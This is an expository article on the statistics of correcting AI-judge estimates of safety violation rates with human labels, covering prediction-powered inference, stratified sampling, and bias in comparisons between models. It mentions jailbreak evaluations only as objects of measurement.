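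Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues require the prediction rule to be independent of the data. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies what happens when a predictor is trained on some of the labels later used to correct it, and notes that PPI has this problem too. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes creates a milder form of the same dependence. The simplest remedy is to use separate labels for improving the judge and for correcting it. When labels are too scarce for that, Lee and Kim recommend either cross-fitting or a single fit with an adjusted variance formula.

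Finally, the human label has to be the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. The f_i cancel in the proof but the Y_i remain, so any mistake in the human labels carries over into the estimate.

### A survey method from 1976

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this method is much older than AI judges. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator for surveys in which a researcher can predict an outcome for everyone in a population but measure it only for a sample. The predictions might come from a regression on census records. The estimator adds the mean prediction over the population to the mean prediction error in the sample. PPI uses the same formula. PPI++, the weighted version, matches the generalised regression estimator from the same literature, with λ as the regression coefficient.

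Mozer's claim that researchers on PPI have not fully acknowledged these roots is a little unfair for the basic estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their estimator of a mean "is the difference estimator" and cited the 1976 paper, and *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* uses the older name throughout. Mozer more usefully matches the two literatures term by term, so evaluators can use survey statisticians' results on which cases to label and how to check the residuals. The difference estimator is exactly unbiased whatever the quality of the predictions. Mozer says the same of the generalised regression estimator, but it is only approximately unbiased because its coefficient is estimated from the sample.

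According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers in three fields invented the method independently. The fields are survey statistics, machine learning, and research on causal inference and missing data. Causal researchers call their version the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator. The name describes its two parts, a prediction for every case and prediction errors weighted by the inverse of each case's chance of having a measured outcome.

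These versions can look different because they average the judge's scores over different responses. The usual PPI formula compares the judge's average score on the labelled responses with its average on the unlabelled ones, rather than on all responses. For model A, the judge flags 697 of the 9,000 unlabelled responses, or 7.74%, so the formula with λ = 1 gives 3.74% instead of 3.8%. Both estimates are valid. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that averaging over all responses is equivalent to averaging over the unlabelled ones with λ set to 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of labelled responses divided by the number of unlabelled ones. Here r is 1/9, so λ is 0.9, and 4.3 + 0.9 × (7.74 − 8.3) gives 3.8%.

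### A fixed set or a population

So far, only the choice of responses to label has been random, and the target has been the rate in a fixed set of 10,000. If the evaluator wants the rate in the population that the prompts came from, drawing the 10,000 is a second random step. Mozer notes that the estimate is the same in both cases, but its uncertainty differs.

Write σe² for the variance of the residuals, σf² for the variance of the judge's scores and σY² for the variance of the human labels. For a fixed set, the variance of the difference estimator is

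σe² (1/n − 1/N).

It falls to zero when people label everything, as it should. (Survey texts define the variance with N − 1 in place of N, which makes no practical difference here.)

For a population, we can take the two random steps in turn. The true rate in a set of N responses varies from one set to the next with variance σY²/N. Given the set, the estimate varies around that set's true rate with the variance above. Because the estimate is right on average for every possible set, the two variances simply add up:

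σe² (1/n − 1/N) + σY²/N.

Mozer's formula for this case has σf²/N where it should have σY²/N, so it uses the variance of the judge's scores instead of the variance of the human labels. The estimate is the sum of the mean score and the mean of the residuals e, so its variance is σf²/N + σe²/n plus twice the covariance of the two means. When the labelled responses are part of the full set, that covariance is Cov(f, e)/N. The covariance term should therefore be 2 Cov(f, e)/N, but Mozer has −σe²/N.

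We can tell which version is right by supposing that people label every response. The estimate is then the mean human label, so its variance must be σY²/N regardless of the judge's labels. Mozer's formula instead gives σf²/N, which is zero if the judge passes every response, even though the rate in a sample of prompts can still differ from the population's rate.

| Target and sampling | Variance | Standard error for model A |
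|---|---|---|
| These 10,000 responses | σe² (1/n − 1/N) | 0.71 points |
| Population, labelled responses within the 10,000 | σe² (1/n − 1/N) + σY²/N | 0.74 points |
| Same, with Mozer's formula | σe² (1/n − 1/N) + σf²/N | 0.76 points |
| Population, 1,000 labelled responses from outside the 10,000 | σe²/n + σf²/N | 0.80 points |

The mistake hardly matters for model A. As Mozer says, the formulas nearly agree when the full set is much larger than the labelled subsample. Mozer's formula makes the interval too wide when the judge's scores vary more than the human labels, as they do here, and too narrow when the scores vary less. If the judge passed every response and people labelled a tenth of them, the formula would understate the variance by 10%.

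The main theorem in Lee and Kim gives the correct variance, but the next step replaces σY² with σf² + σe², which is valid only if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with its residuals. For model A, σY² is 0.038, while σf² + σe² is 0.128. A judge that answers only yes or no cannot meet this condition unless it is perfect, because its residual is 0 or −1 when it flags a response and 0 or +1 when it passes one.

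Their substitution gives the formula in the last row of the table, which is for separate samples and is also the standard one for PPI. For a yes-or-no judge, the correlation between scores and residuals is never positive, so an evaluator who applies this formula to a labelled subsample of the same responses will get an interval that is slightly too wide. This mistake is conservative, but *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the general rule that an analyst must account for the joint covariance when one sample is part of the other.

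Evaluators who care only about a fixed set can still use PPI, although Mozer associates it with populations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues include an appendix on fixed sets with a randomly chosen labelled subset. The mean judge score over the full set is then known, so all the uncertainty comes from the correction.

### A test on shopping searches

Testing the correction requires data in which the true answer is known. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used ESCI, a public collection of Amazon shopping searches in which people have already judged whether each product is relevant. The paper estimated Precision@4, the share of the top four results that are relevant, which had a true value of 89.73%. Precision@4 measures search quality rather than safety, but it is a mean of human verdicts, so the same algebra applies.

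They drew 50 samples of 30 searches and pretended to have human labels only for those. For up to 60,000 searches, an AI judge estimated the probability that each product was relevant. The judge's score for a search is its expected Precision@4, which is the average of the four products' probabilities. (Divekar and Majumder get the same number by summing over all 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant products.) The table gives their results with 60,000 searches, in percentage points.

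| Judge | Bias | Standard error | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | 1.04 | 4.45 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.70 | 3.50 | $946 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 3.86 | $79 |
| Jina Turbo, a ranking model | 0.51 | 4.26 | under $5 |

Using Sonnet as the judge reduces the standard error by 21%, the same reduction as labelling about 49 searches instead of 30. The judges' uncorrected estimates were clearly biased.

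The differences in the bias column mean very little. Human labels show the largest bias in the table, even though labels from a random sample are exactly unbiased, because an average over 50 samples is uncertain by about 0.6 points for the human labels and 0.5 for Sonnet. All four figures are compatible with no bias, so the experiment supports the theory, but it could easily have missed a bias of half a point.

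The size of the gain in precision is also open to doubt. A second table in the same paper, on the effect of judging more searches, includes the same combination of 30 labelled searches and 60,000 judged ones, but there Sonnet's standard error is 4.45, no better than with human labels alone, and Haiku's is 4.80. Sonnet's lowest standard error in that table is 3.45, with only 300 judged searches. More judged searches should not make the estimate worse if λ stays the same. The two tables may use different values of λ, and chance probably explains some of the difference, because a standard error calculated from 50 samples is uncertain by about 10%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a short follow-up, reports only the more favourable 3.50.

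Divekar and Majumder conclude that 3,000 judged searches do about as well as 60,000. Their results are too noisy to establish this, but the variance formula supports it. With 30 labels and 3,000 judged searches, σe²/n is already far larger than σf²/N unless the judge is extremely accurate, and judging more searches reduces only σf²/N.

Their procedure also departs from the conditions of the proof. Before applying the correction, they calibrated the judge on the labelled searches with isotonic regression, which rescales scores to fit the human labels as closely as possible without changing the order of the scores. The rescaled scores on those searches have the same mean as the labels, so if the same labels then supply the correction, the mean residual is zero and the correction changes nothing. The result should still be roughly right in large samples, much as it is with an estimated λ, but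 the exact guarantee no longer applies, and 30 searches is a small sample. Cross-fitting the calibration would solve the problem.

Divekar and Majumder then used the method to choose between Amazon's existing search system in India and two new versions that rewrote customers' queries. People labelled 100 searches and Claude 3 Sonnet judged another 8,400. When partial matches counted as irrelevant, the corrected Precision@4 was 60.3% for the first new version, 59.4% for the second and 55.3% for the existing system. They shifted all the published figures by an undisclosed amount to protect commercial data. In a live test, the first version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%.

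Divekar presents this as confirmation that the method identified the best system, but the human labels alone would have identified it. The first new version scored higher than the second on all six of the paper's measures using only the human labels, but on only three using the corrected estimates. The measures cover the top one, two or four results, each with a strict or loose definition of relevance.

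The same results show that the human labels determine what the method estimates. For the existing system, Sonnet's average score was 74.9% under both definitions of relevance, but the corrected Precision@4 was 55.3% when people counted partial matches as irrelevant and 89.5% when they counted them as relevant.

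## How responses are chosen for human labelling

Responses need not all have the same chance of receiving a human label, as long as the evaluator knows each chance and none is zero. An evaluator with 1,000 labels to spend can therefore send more of them to the responses where they are most informative. The judge's verdicts are a natural guide, because they divide the set into flagged and passed responses:

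violation rate = (flagged share × violation rate among flagged) + (passed share × violation rate among passed).

Model A's overall violation rate is 7.8% × 38.5% + 92.2% × 1.1%, or 3.0% + 1.0% = 4.0%. The judge's scores give the two shares (7.8% and 92.2%) exactly, but only people can supply the two violation rates (38.5% and 1.1%), and an evaluator needs both rates to calculate the total.

### A simple random sample

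In a simple random sample of 1,000 responses, about 78 labels go to flagged responses and 922 to passed ones. Because every response is equally likely to be chosen, the evaluator can estimate almost anything from the sample without weights, including the violation rate, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the rate in a subgroup that wasn't planned in advance. The evaluator can also use the same labels later to correct a different judge. But labellers spend most of their time on easy cases, since about 912 of the 922 passed responses will be non-violating.

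The evaluator can get a more precise estimate from these labels by calculating the violation rate separately for flagged and passed responses, then weighting each rate by that group's known share of all responses. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and Mozer recommends it to users of PPI. In the earlier sample, people found violations in 33 of 83 flagged responses and 10 of 917 passed ones, which gives 7.8% × 39.8% + 92.2% × 1.1%, or 4.1%. For a yes-or-no judge, this equals the tuned estimator with λ set to the slope in the sample. The standard error is 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for the human labels alone and 0.71 for the unscaled difference estimator.

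### Stratifying by the judge's verdict

An evaluator can also decide in advance how many responses to label in each group. Suppose people read 300 of the 780 flagged responses and 700 of the 9,220 passed ones, chosen at random within each group, and find 115 violations in the flagged sample and 8 in the passed sample.

The raw share of violations is 123 in 1,000, or 12.3%, which is three times the true rate because the sample contains far too many flagged responses. Weighting fixes this. Each labelled response in the flagged group stands for 780/300, or 2.6, responses, and each one in the passed group stands for 9,220/700, or 13.2. The estimate is therefore

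(115 × 2.6 + 8 × 13.2) / 10,000 = 4.0%.

Estimates of every other quantity require the same weights. For example, the judge flagged 115 of the 123 violations that people found, which gives an unweighted sensitivity of 93%. The weighted estimate is 74%, close to the true value of 75%.

Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, prove that a difference estimator weighted in this way is unbiased. The groups, or strata, can depend on anything the evaluator can see before labelling starts, including the judge's scores, but not on the human labels. When the strata are the judge's verdicts, every response in a stratum has the same score, so the scores cancel, leaving only the weighted human labels and no λ to choose, even for the judge that is always wrong. The judge affects the estimate only by determining which responses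 people are more likely to read.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compares several procedures and recommends a similar starting point. It advises evaluators to first use the scores to organise a simple sample of responses for human labelling, and to add further corrections only if the improvement justifies the full cost.

To choose the split, write W for a group's share of the set, N for its size, n for its number of labels and S² for the variance of the human labels within it, using 1 for the flagged group and 0 for the passed group. The variance of the estimate is

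W₁²S₁² (1/n₁ − 1/N₁) + W₀²S₀² (1/n₀ − 1/N₀).

For a yes-or-no label, S² is the group's violation rate times one minus that rate. This gives S₁ = √(0.385 × 0.615) = 0.487 and S₀ = √(0.0108 × 0.9892) = 0.104. With 300 and 700 labels, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points. (Many textbook formulas leave out the 1/N terms, which would give 0.42.)

Moving one label from the passed group to the flagged group lowers the first term by about W₁²S₁²/n₁² and raises the second by about W₀²S₀²/n₀². At the best split these two changes are equal, because otherwise moving a label one way or the other would still help. Therefore

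n₁ / n₀ = W₁S₁ / (W₀S₀) = 0.0379 / 0.0955.

Out of 1,000 labels, 284 should go to flagged responses and 716 to passed ones. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

| Flagged responses labelled | Passed responses labelled | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (proportional) | 922 | 0.51 |
| 284 (best) | 716 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.43 |
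| 780 (all) | 220 | 0.64 |

The standard error hardly changes near the best split, so a rough guess at the two violation rates is enough to choose it. A simple random sample would need substantially more labels for the same precision, about 1,600 with post-stratification or 2,000 without the judge.

The last row is a warning against the natural choice of having people check every flagged response first. This leaves only 220 labels for the passed responses, so each labelled one must represent 42 others. The resulting estimate is less precise than one from labelling 1,000 random responses without a judge.

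*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) shows the same imbalance in an audit of a benchmark that tests whether AI models can turn questions into database queries. Experts looked for defects in all 73 reference answers that an earlier check had flagged, and in samples of the others. The estimated defect rate had a standard error of 2.7 points, and three quarters of the estimate's variance came from the questions that the earlier check had never examined.

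Mozer and colleagues divide the gain from stratification into two parts. One comes from differences in the mean residual between strata. For model A, the mean residual is −61.5 points among flagged responses and +1.1 among passed ones, and this gap accounts for half of the residuals' variance. Even a proportional split removes that half, which reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.51. The other part comes from how the labels are divided between the strata, and it can be negative, as when people check every flagged response.

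### A separate chance for each response

Many judges give a probability instead of a yes or no, which lets the evaluator give every response its own chance of selection, π_i. The estimator becomes

(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/N) Σ D_i (Y_i − f_i) / π_i.

This is inverse-probability weighting, and the earlier proof still works because averaging over the possible samples replaces each D_i with π_i. If the evaluator makes a separate random draw for each response, the variance is

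(1/N²) Σ (1/π_i − 1)(Y_i − f_i)².

Responses with large residuals should therefore have a high chance of being chosen for labelling. The evaluator does not know the residuals in advance, but can often guess where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. A software package described in GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* makes each response's chance of being chosen proportional to the judge's uncertainty about it. Social media companies have used related methods for years to measure how much prohibited content their users see. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Facebook released a tool in 2017 that combines model scores with random sampling.

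Deciding at random whether to label each response is slightly less efficient than labelling a fixed number in each group, because the number of labels in each group then varies by chance. If every flagged response has a 50% chance of being labelled and every passed one has a 6.6% chance, people will label about 1,000 responses, but the standard error with the judge's raw verdicts is 0.44 percentage points instead of 0.39.

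A bigger danger is a judge that is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge rates the 100 violations it missed as safe with such high confidence that each has only a 1% chance of being labelled. The estimate is still unbiased, but 37% of samples will contain none of the 100. Each one that appears counts as 100 responses and raises the estimate by one percentage point. These 100 responses alone produce a standard error of 1.0 points, which is larger than the standard error from ignoring the judge. Giving every response at least a 5% chance of being labelled would reduce their contribution to 0.44 points.

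The evaluator can also change the chances as labels come in, as long as each chance is fixed and recorded before the draw. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such a method, whose intervals stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. The tests used judges whose scores were all too high, judges that mostly made the same mistakes, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. The intervals stayed valid in each test because people still checked randomly chosen cases. The method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

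### Labelling only the flagged responses

People who read only flagged responses can estimate the judge's precision, the share of flags that are correct. For model A, multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives 7.8% × 38.5% = 3.0%. This matches the result of manually reviewing every flag, and again leaves out the 100 missed violations. Labelling more flags reduces the sampling error but does not move the estimate towards the true rate of 4.0%. Without any labels for the 9,220 passed responses, the violation rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 95.2%.

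*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied how well AI judges measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, five attack methods and four open-weight models. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1, and people read only the responses that scored above 0.5. They rated each one from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

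The paper's sample figures contain errors. Its authors labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers did 4,272, which makes 6,642. The abstract gives this total, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also swaps two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It describes the two groups as relatively balanced, but only 21.6% of the labelled flags were correct, so there were more than three wrong flags for each correct one.

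The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half of those for each combination of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and the paper concludes that judges do about as well as a coin flip in this kind of safety test. It gives the average accuracy over all judges as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. One judge scored 45% on one model's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% on another's.

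That conclusion is too broad, because the selection of responses strongly affects the accuracies. A judge that always gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT would flag all 2,746 responses and be correct on exactly half of them, even if it were highly accurate over all the responses the models gave. Model A's judge is correct on 94.2% of all responses but on only 38.5% of those it flags. Most of the responses in the jailbreak study were refusals or irrelevant answers, which are usually easier to judge, and people labelled only the few that StrongREJECT had flagged.

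The study shows that the other judges were poor at telling StrongREJECT's correct flags from its wrong ones, which suggests that adding a second judge to check the first would not have helped much. But the accuracies do not describe how the judges perform on all responses, and the labels cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The paper argues that labelling the passed responses would use up the budget on cases where people and the judge agree. That is probably true of most of them, but a modest random sample of these responses would have tested it.

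The study's evidence on inflated success rates is stronger because its design can measure wrong flags. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses it produces, and some methods make thousands of attempts. With model A's judge, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one wrong flag 99.4% of the time if the errors were independent. The study therefore multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction.

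This correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flag. If the judge flags several responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the judge's precision. With a precision of 21.6% and five independent flags, that chance is about 70%. The paper notes this and recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

The judge's precision also varies between models, because it depends on how common violations are. If retraining reduced model A's violation rate to 1.0%, the same judge would flag 5.7% of responses, and only 13% of those flags would be correct. An evaluator who multiplied this flag rate by the old precision of 38.5% would report a violation rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate, although the violations the judge caught would make up only 0.75% of responses.

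### Audits that include passed responses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, also corrected a judge's rate by its precision, but checked what the correction left out. They trained 150 small language models to test whether models with the same training data are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and used the judge WildGuard to decide whether each response was a refusal.

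The first audit covered 1,200 responses from 15 models and oversampled cases where WildGuard disagreed with a second judge, so that these made up 40% of the sample. WildGuard was right in 40% of the disagreements but more than 91% of the cases where the judges agreed. Its raw accuracy in the sample was therefore 0.758. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection raised the estimate to 0.880, with an interval from 0.853 to 0.905.

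The judge passed the audit only because its accuracy was weighted. Chang and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 0.85 overall and at least 0.75 for each model, and they changed this rule from raw to weighted accuracy before labelling anything. With raw accuracy, the judge would have failed overall and for six of the 15 models. The change was right because raw accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the sample, which the auditors had set themselves.

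They also report a κ of 0.517 between the judge and people, far below the 0.8 they had predicted. κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The 0.517 is probably unweighted, because the κ values in a table of results by source are labelled that way, and a raw accuracy of 0.758 would give a κ of 0.516 if refusals and non-refusals were equally common. If so, it describes the oversampled mixture and isn't comparable with the weighted accuracy of 0.880.

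Unequal weights can make an accuracy estimate imprecise and sensitive to a single label. The lowest weighted accuracy for any model was 0.782, with an interval from 0.597 to 0.947. For two of the models, reversing the human label on one heavily weighted response would have lowered the accuracy below 0.75.

A second audit covered 400 responses to jailbreak prompts from all 150 models. The judge counted 54.9% of responses as non-refusals, while people counted 29.7%. The judge's precision was 52.8%, so the corrected rate is 54.9% × 52.8%, or 29.0%. Because people had also read responses the judge had passed, Chang and colleagues knew that it missed only 2.3% of the non-refusals. The correction therefore left out 0.7% of all responses. The equivalent figure for *A Coin Flip for Safety* is unknown.

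A judge's flags can be highly precise even when its misses badly bias the estimated rate. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example from economics in which a language model labelled remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements. When people compared its flags with the text of the advertisements, about 95% were correct. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. It flagged 6.9% of the advertisements, while employers had marked 13.4%. Multiplying the 6.9% by the precision would have lowered it, moving the estimate further from the employers' figure.

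Farahat was mainly interested in the pay gap between remote and other jobs. On a logarithmic scale, the gap was 0.086 using the model's labels and about 0.14 after correction, so the uncorrected estimate was nearly 40% too low. The remote jobs the model missed paid more than those it found, because it tended to miss brief mentions of remote work in long advertisements, which were usually for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. A safety judge might similarly miss the most serious violations if they tend to appear in long, technical responses.

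Farahat's remedy is to have people label both flagged and unflagged cases. A pilot of 150 to 300 labels, with at least two in every stratum, shows roughly where the errors are. Farahat then uses Neyman allocation to divide a second wave of labels among the strata, without treating a stratum as error-free just because the pilot found no errors there. The two waves are combined using each case's overall chance of selection. The resulting estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the chances of selection in the second wave depend on the results of the first. To keep the estimate exactly unbiased, an evaluator can calculate a separate estimate from each wave and average the two with weights fixed in advance.

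Farahat also gives a rule for the total number of labels, (Σ W S)² / v, where the sum runs over the strata and v is the variance the evaluator will accept. A standard error of 0.25 points for model A would require 0.1334² / 0.0025², or about 2,850 labels. This is more than needed, because the set of responses is fixed and people will read a sizeable part of it. With a correction for this, about 1,960 labels are enough.

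Researchers still need to read passed responses when they use several judges. In a set of 4,000,000 responses, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that 3 of 96 labelled responses that two judges had both passed were harmful. Both judges had passed 3,819,738 responses in total, so the same share would amount to about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as among all the responses that either judge had flagged.

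### Convenience samples and hand-picked cases

Evaluators often already have some human labels, perhaps from user complaints, an earlier project or the responses that were easiest to read. Nobody knows how likely each response was to be included in such a sample, so evaluators cannot calculate weights.

Suppose half of model A's responses are in English and people label only those. The judge makes 140 wrong flags and 20 misses among the 5,000 English responses, and 340 wrong flags and 80 misses among the other 5,000. The mean residual is −2.4 points in English but −3.8 points overall. Correcting the full set with English labels gives 7.8 − 2.4, or 5.4%, and labelling more English responses will not bring this closer to the true rate of 4.0%. If people choose the English responses at random, the labels give a valid estimate for the English half. Extending it to the full set requires assuming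 that the judge has the same mean residual in both halves. Choosing responses at random from the full set avoids that assumption.

Selecting responses carefully, by hand or by algorithm, raises the same problem. *Metric Match* (2026) proposes using several judges' scores to select the responses that will best show how one judge's scores relate to people's. This may measure a judge's reliability well with few labels. But unless every response has a known chance of selection, the labels cannot be used to correct the violation rate without bias.

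Selection can also enter after the first round of labelling. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people review all 84 responses on which its judge and the first human label disagreed. Without knowing either verdict, the reviewers agreed with the judge in 18 cases. But nobody reviewed the responses where the judge and the first label agreed, so the second review could only reduce the judge's measured error count. Reviewing a random sample of those responses as well would have given an estimate of how often both were wrong.

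When only a convenience sample is available, Mozer suggests borrowing a form of sensitivity analysis from observational research. It calculates how different the judge's errors would have to be in the unlabelled responses to change the conclusion. In the example, an evaluator who assumed a mean residual of −2.4 points everywhere might want to claim that the violation rate is below 6%. That claim would be wrong if the mean residual in the other half were above −1.2 points.

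## Comparing two models or safeguards

The main purpose of an evaluation is often to compare two conditions, for example to find out whether a new model breaks the rules less often than the old one, or whether a safeguard works. The comparison can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, just as a correction based only on English responses is wrong if the judge errs more often in other languages. Each condition is called an arm, as in a drug trial.

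### What randomising users achieves

Suppose a company randomly assigns 20,000 users, half to model A and half to model B, and records one response per user. The two groups will make similar requests on average, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the models. This holds for every outcome the company records, including the judge's verdict. If the judge flags 7.8% of model A's responses and 12.6% of model B's, switching users from A to B increases the share of responses the judge flags by about 4.8 percentage points.

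Model B might not violate the rule more often than model A. Suppose both models violate it in 4.0% of their responses, and the judge catches 75% of the violations by either model. Its specificity is 95% on model A but only 90% on model B, perhaps because B tends to describe a dangerous request in detail before refusing it. In 10,000 responses from B, the judge then flags 300 of the 400 violations and 960 of the 9,600 non-violating responses, for a total of 12.6%, compared with 7.8% for A. The experiment correctly estimates the effect of switching models on verdicts, even though switching has no effect on violations.

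To see this in general, write θ for an arm's violation rate, p for its flagged share and δ for its mean residual, so that p = θ − δ. Subtracting one arm from the other gives

p_B − p_A = (θ_B − θ_A) + (δ_A − δ_B).

The last bracket is the differential error. Randomising users does not make it zero, because the judge's mistakes depend on what the models write after users are assigned.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for attacks on AI models. An attack can succeed according to a judge or according to an "oracle", such as an expert ruling on whether the response broke the company's policy. Evaluators usually measure success according to the judge, although they want to know about success according to the oracle.

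Comparisons also require the two rates to be defined in the same way. A medical researcher would not compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. In tests of AI models, though, one attack may count as successful if the best of several responses complies, while another gets only one attempt. Human labels cannot fix this mismatch, because both rates could be accurate and still measure different things.

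Outside a live product, an evaluator can have both models answer every prompt. This removes any chance difference between the two sets of prompts, but the judge would still flag 7.8% of A's responses and 12.6% of B's.

### Scoring prompts and scoring responses

A judge can also help a comparison by scoring the prompts. Suppose it rates 10% of prompts as high-risk, and model A violates the rule on 31% of these and 1% of the others, for an overall violation rate of 4.0%. If by chance 10.3% of B's users send high-risk prompts and 9.7% of A's do, B's violation rate will be about 0.18 points higher even if the models behave identically. Regression adjustment can remove this difference.

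A prompt's risk score is a safe predictor because, like a patient's age in a drug trial, it would be the same whichever model received the prompt. If the regression estimates the score's slope, an inaccurate score can only make the estimate less precise. The judge must score the prompt without seeing the response, and in a conversation it should score only the user's first message. Later messages depend on the model's replies, so their scores also depend on the model.

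Adjusting for scores of the responses needs more care, because it can hide a real difference between the models. Suppose model A violates in 4% of responses and model B in 8%, and the judge is perfect. If an analyst regresses the human label on an indicator for the model and the response's score, the regression in effect compares the two models' responses that received the same score. For both models, all the flagged responses are violations and none of the passed responses are, so the models don't differ among responses with the same score. The estimated effect of the model is therefore exactly zero, when the true effect is four percentage points.

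The regression hides less of the effect when the judge is less accurate. If the judge had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% on both models, the same regression would estimate an effect of 2.7 points in a large sample. Adjusting for the judge's verdict is the same mistake as adjusting a drug trial for a blood test taken after treatment, when the drug may already have changed the test result.

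Response scores are still useful if the evaluator has one from each model for every prompt. Suppose the evaluator generates both models' responses to 1,000 prompts, has the judge score all 2,000 responses, and only then decides at random which of the two responses to each prompt a person will read. Write f_i(A) and f_i(B) for the scores of the two responses to prompt i. The estimated violation rate for model B is

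(mean of f(B) over all prompts) + (mean of Y − f(B) over the prompts where a person read B's response).

The estimate for model A has the same form, with f(A). Both scores are fixed before the random draw. Arbour and colleagues likewise use two predictions per participant, one for each treatment, and treat them as fixed before assignment. With a perfect judge, the residuals are zero, so the estimated difference equals the true difference between the two sets of responses.

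In a regression, the analyst has to subtract each model's mean score over all prompts from that model's scores, as with the separate predictions m(1) and m(0) in the drug trial. If the analyst instead enters the unadjusted scores of the responses people read as a single column, or subtracts one overall mean from all of them, the regression removes the difference between the models along with the chance imbalance.

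In a live product, each user sees a response from only one model. The company could send each user's first message to both models separately and score those responses, using the same procedure for everyone. These scores are valid predictors, but probably weaker, because a model can respond differently to the same message. They also provide little information about the later stages of a conversation, which depend on the model the user actually talked to.

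The evaluator can use response scores to correct each model's violation rate separately, even without the other model's responses. The correction compares a model's labelled responses with all of its responses, so the random step that matters is the choice of which responses people label. Responses are scored after users are assigned to models but before this choice, so the scores cannot depend on it.

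### One correction for both models, or one for each

Suppose people label 1,000 responses from each model. The evaluator might calculate one mean residual from all 2,000 labels and add it to both flagged shares. Mozer calls this a pooled correction and shows that it leaves the comparison biased.

The derivation takes two lines. If c is the correction, the estimates for the two models are p_A + c and p_B + c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

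p_B − p_A = (θ_B − θ_A) + (δ_A − δ_B),

because c cancels. The bias is δ_A − δ_B, or δ₀ − δ₁ in Mozer's notation, where 0 is the control arm and 1 the treated arm. The table shows the expected results for the two models.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Flagged share | 7.8% | 12.6% | 4.8 points |
| Mean residual | −3.8 points | −8.6 points | −4.8 points |
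| Estimate with the pooled correction (−6.2) | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.8 points |
| Estimate with separate corrections | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |

The pooled correction gets the average over the two models right, since 1.6% and 6.4% average 4.0%. An evaluator who wanted only the overall violation rate could use it. But c cancels when the two models are compared, so the corrected difference equals the uncorrected one in every sample, no matter how many responses people label. The same happens if all the labels come from model A and the evaluator applies A's mean residual to both models.

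Weighting the judge's scores by λ does not solve the problem. If both estimates use the same pooled labels, the estimated difference is λ(p_B − p_A), so the labels affect it only through the choice of λ. With λ = 0, the estimated difference would be zero for every pair of models.

A pooled correction can also give a misleadingly narrow interval. If the 20,000 prompts are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the difference in flagged shares runs from about 4.0 to 5.6 points. This interval is reasonable for the effect on verdicts, but an evaluator who presents it as the effect on violations will report a wrong estimate with too little uncertainty.

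Calculating the mean residual separately for each model removes the bias. Each model's mean residual is an unbiased estimate of that model's δ, by the same proof as for a single model, however inaccurate the judge is and whatever share of each model's responses people label. This often requires no extra work from the labellers, but the evaluator needs to record which model gave each labelled response and have a random sample from each model. Mozer notes that survey statisticians routinely make separate estimates for separate groups, but that the literature on PPI usually presents one correction for the whole sample.

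Separate corrections leave more uncertainty than a pooled one because the estimated difference then depends on the human labels. With 1,000 randomly chosen responses labelled per model, weighting the flagged and passed responses by their known shares gives a standard error of about 0.74 points for the difference, compared with 0.83 from human labels alone. The 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out the false difference of 4.8 points.

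Pooling the labels when a test finds no difference between the two mean residuals is risky for an evaluator with fewer labels. With 200 labels per model, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so a conventional test would detect the real difference of 4.8 points only about 41% of the time. The rest of the time, the evaluator would pool the labels and report the full false difference.

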